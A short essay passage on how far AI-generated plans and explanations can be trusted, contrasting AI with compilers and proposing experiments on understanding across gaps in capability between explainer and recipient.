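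The comparison with programming languages is limited because an AI system turns a vague request into a plan by a process that nobody specified. A compiler translates a developer's code by fixed rules that people wrote and have tested for decades, and it has no stake in the result. The optimistic reading is therefore most plausible for proofs, code and other work with a precise standard of success, and the pessimistic one for advice on policy or strategy, where people may disagree for years about whether a decision was right.

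Researchers could learn more by giving the same explanation to recipients who are less capable than the explainer by varying amounts, and testing whether understanding declines gradually as the gap widens or stops at some point. They could include weaker AI models to test recipients less capable than the human volunteers. Results from models might not hold for people, though, just as the simulated patients in the medical trial were an uncertain guide to real ones.
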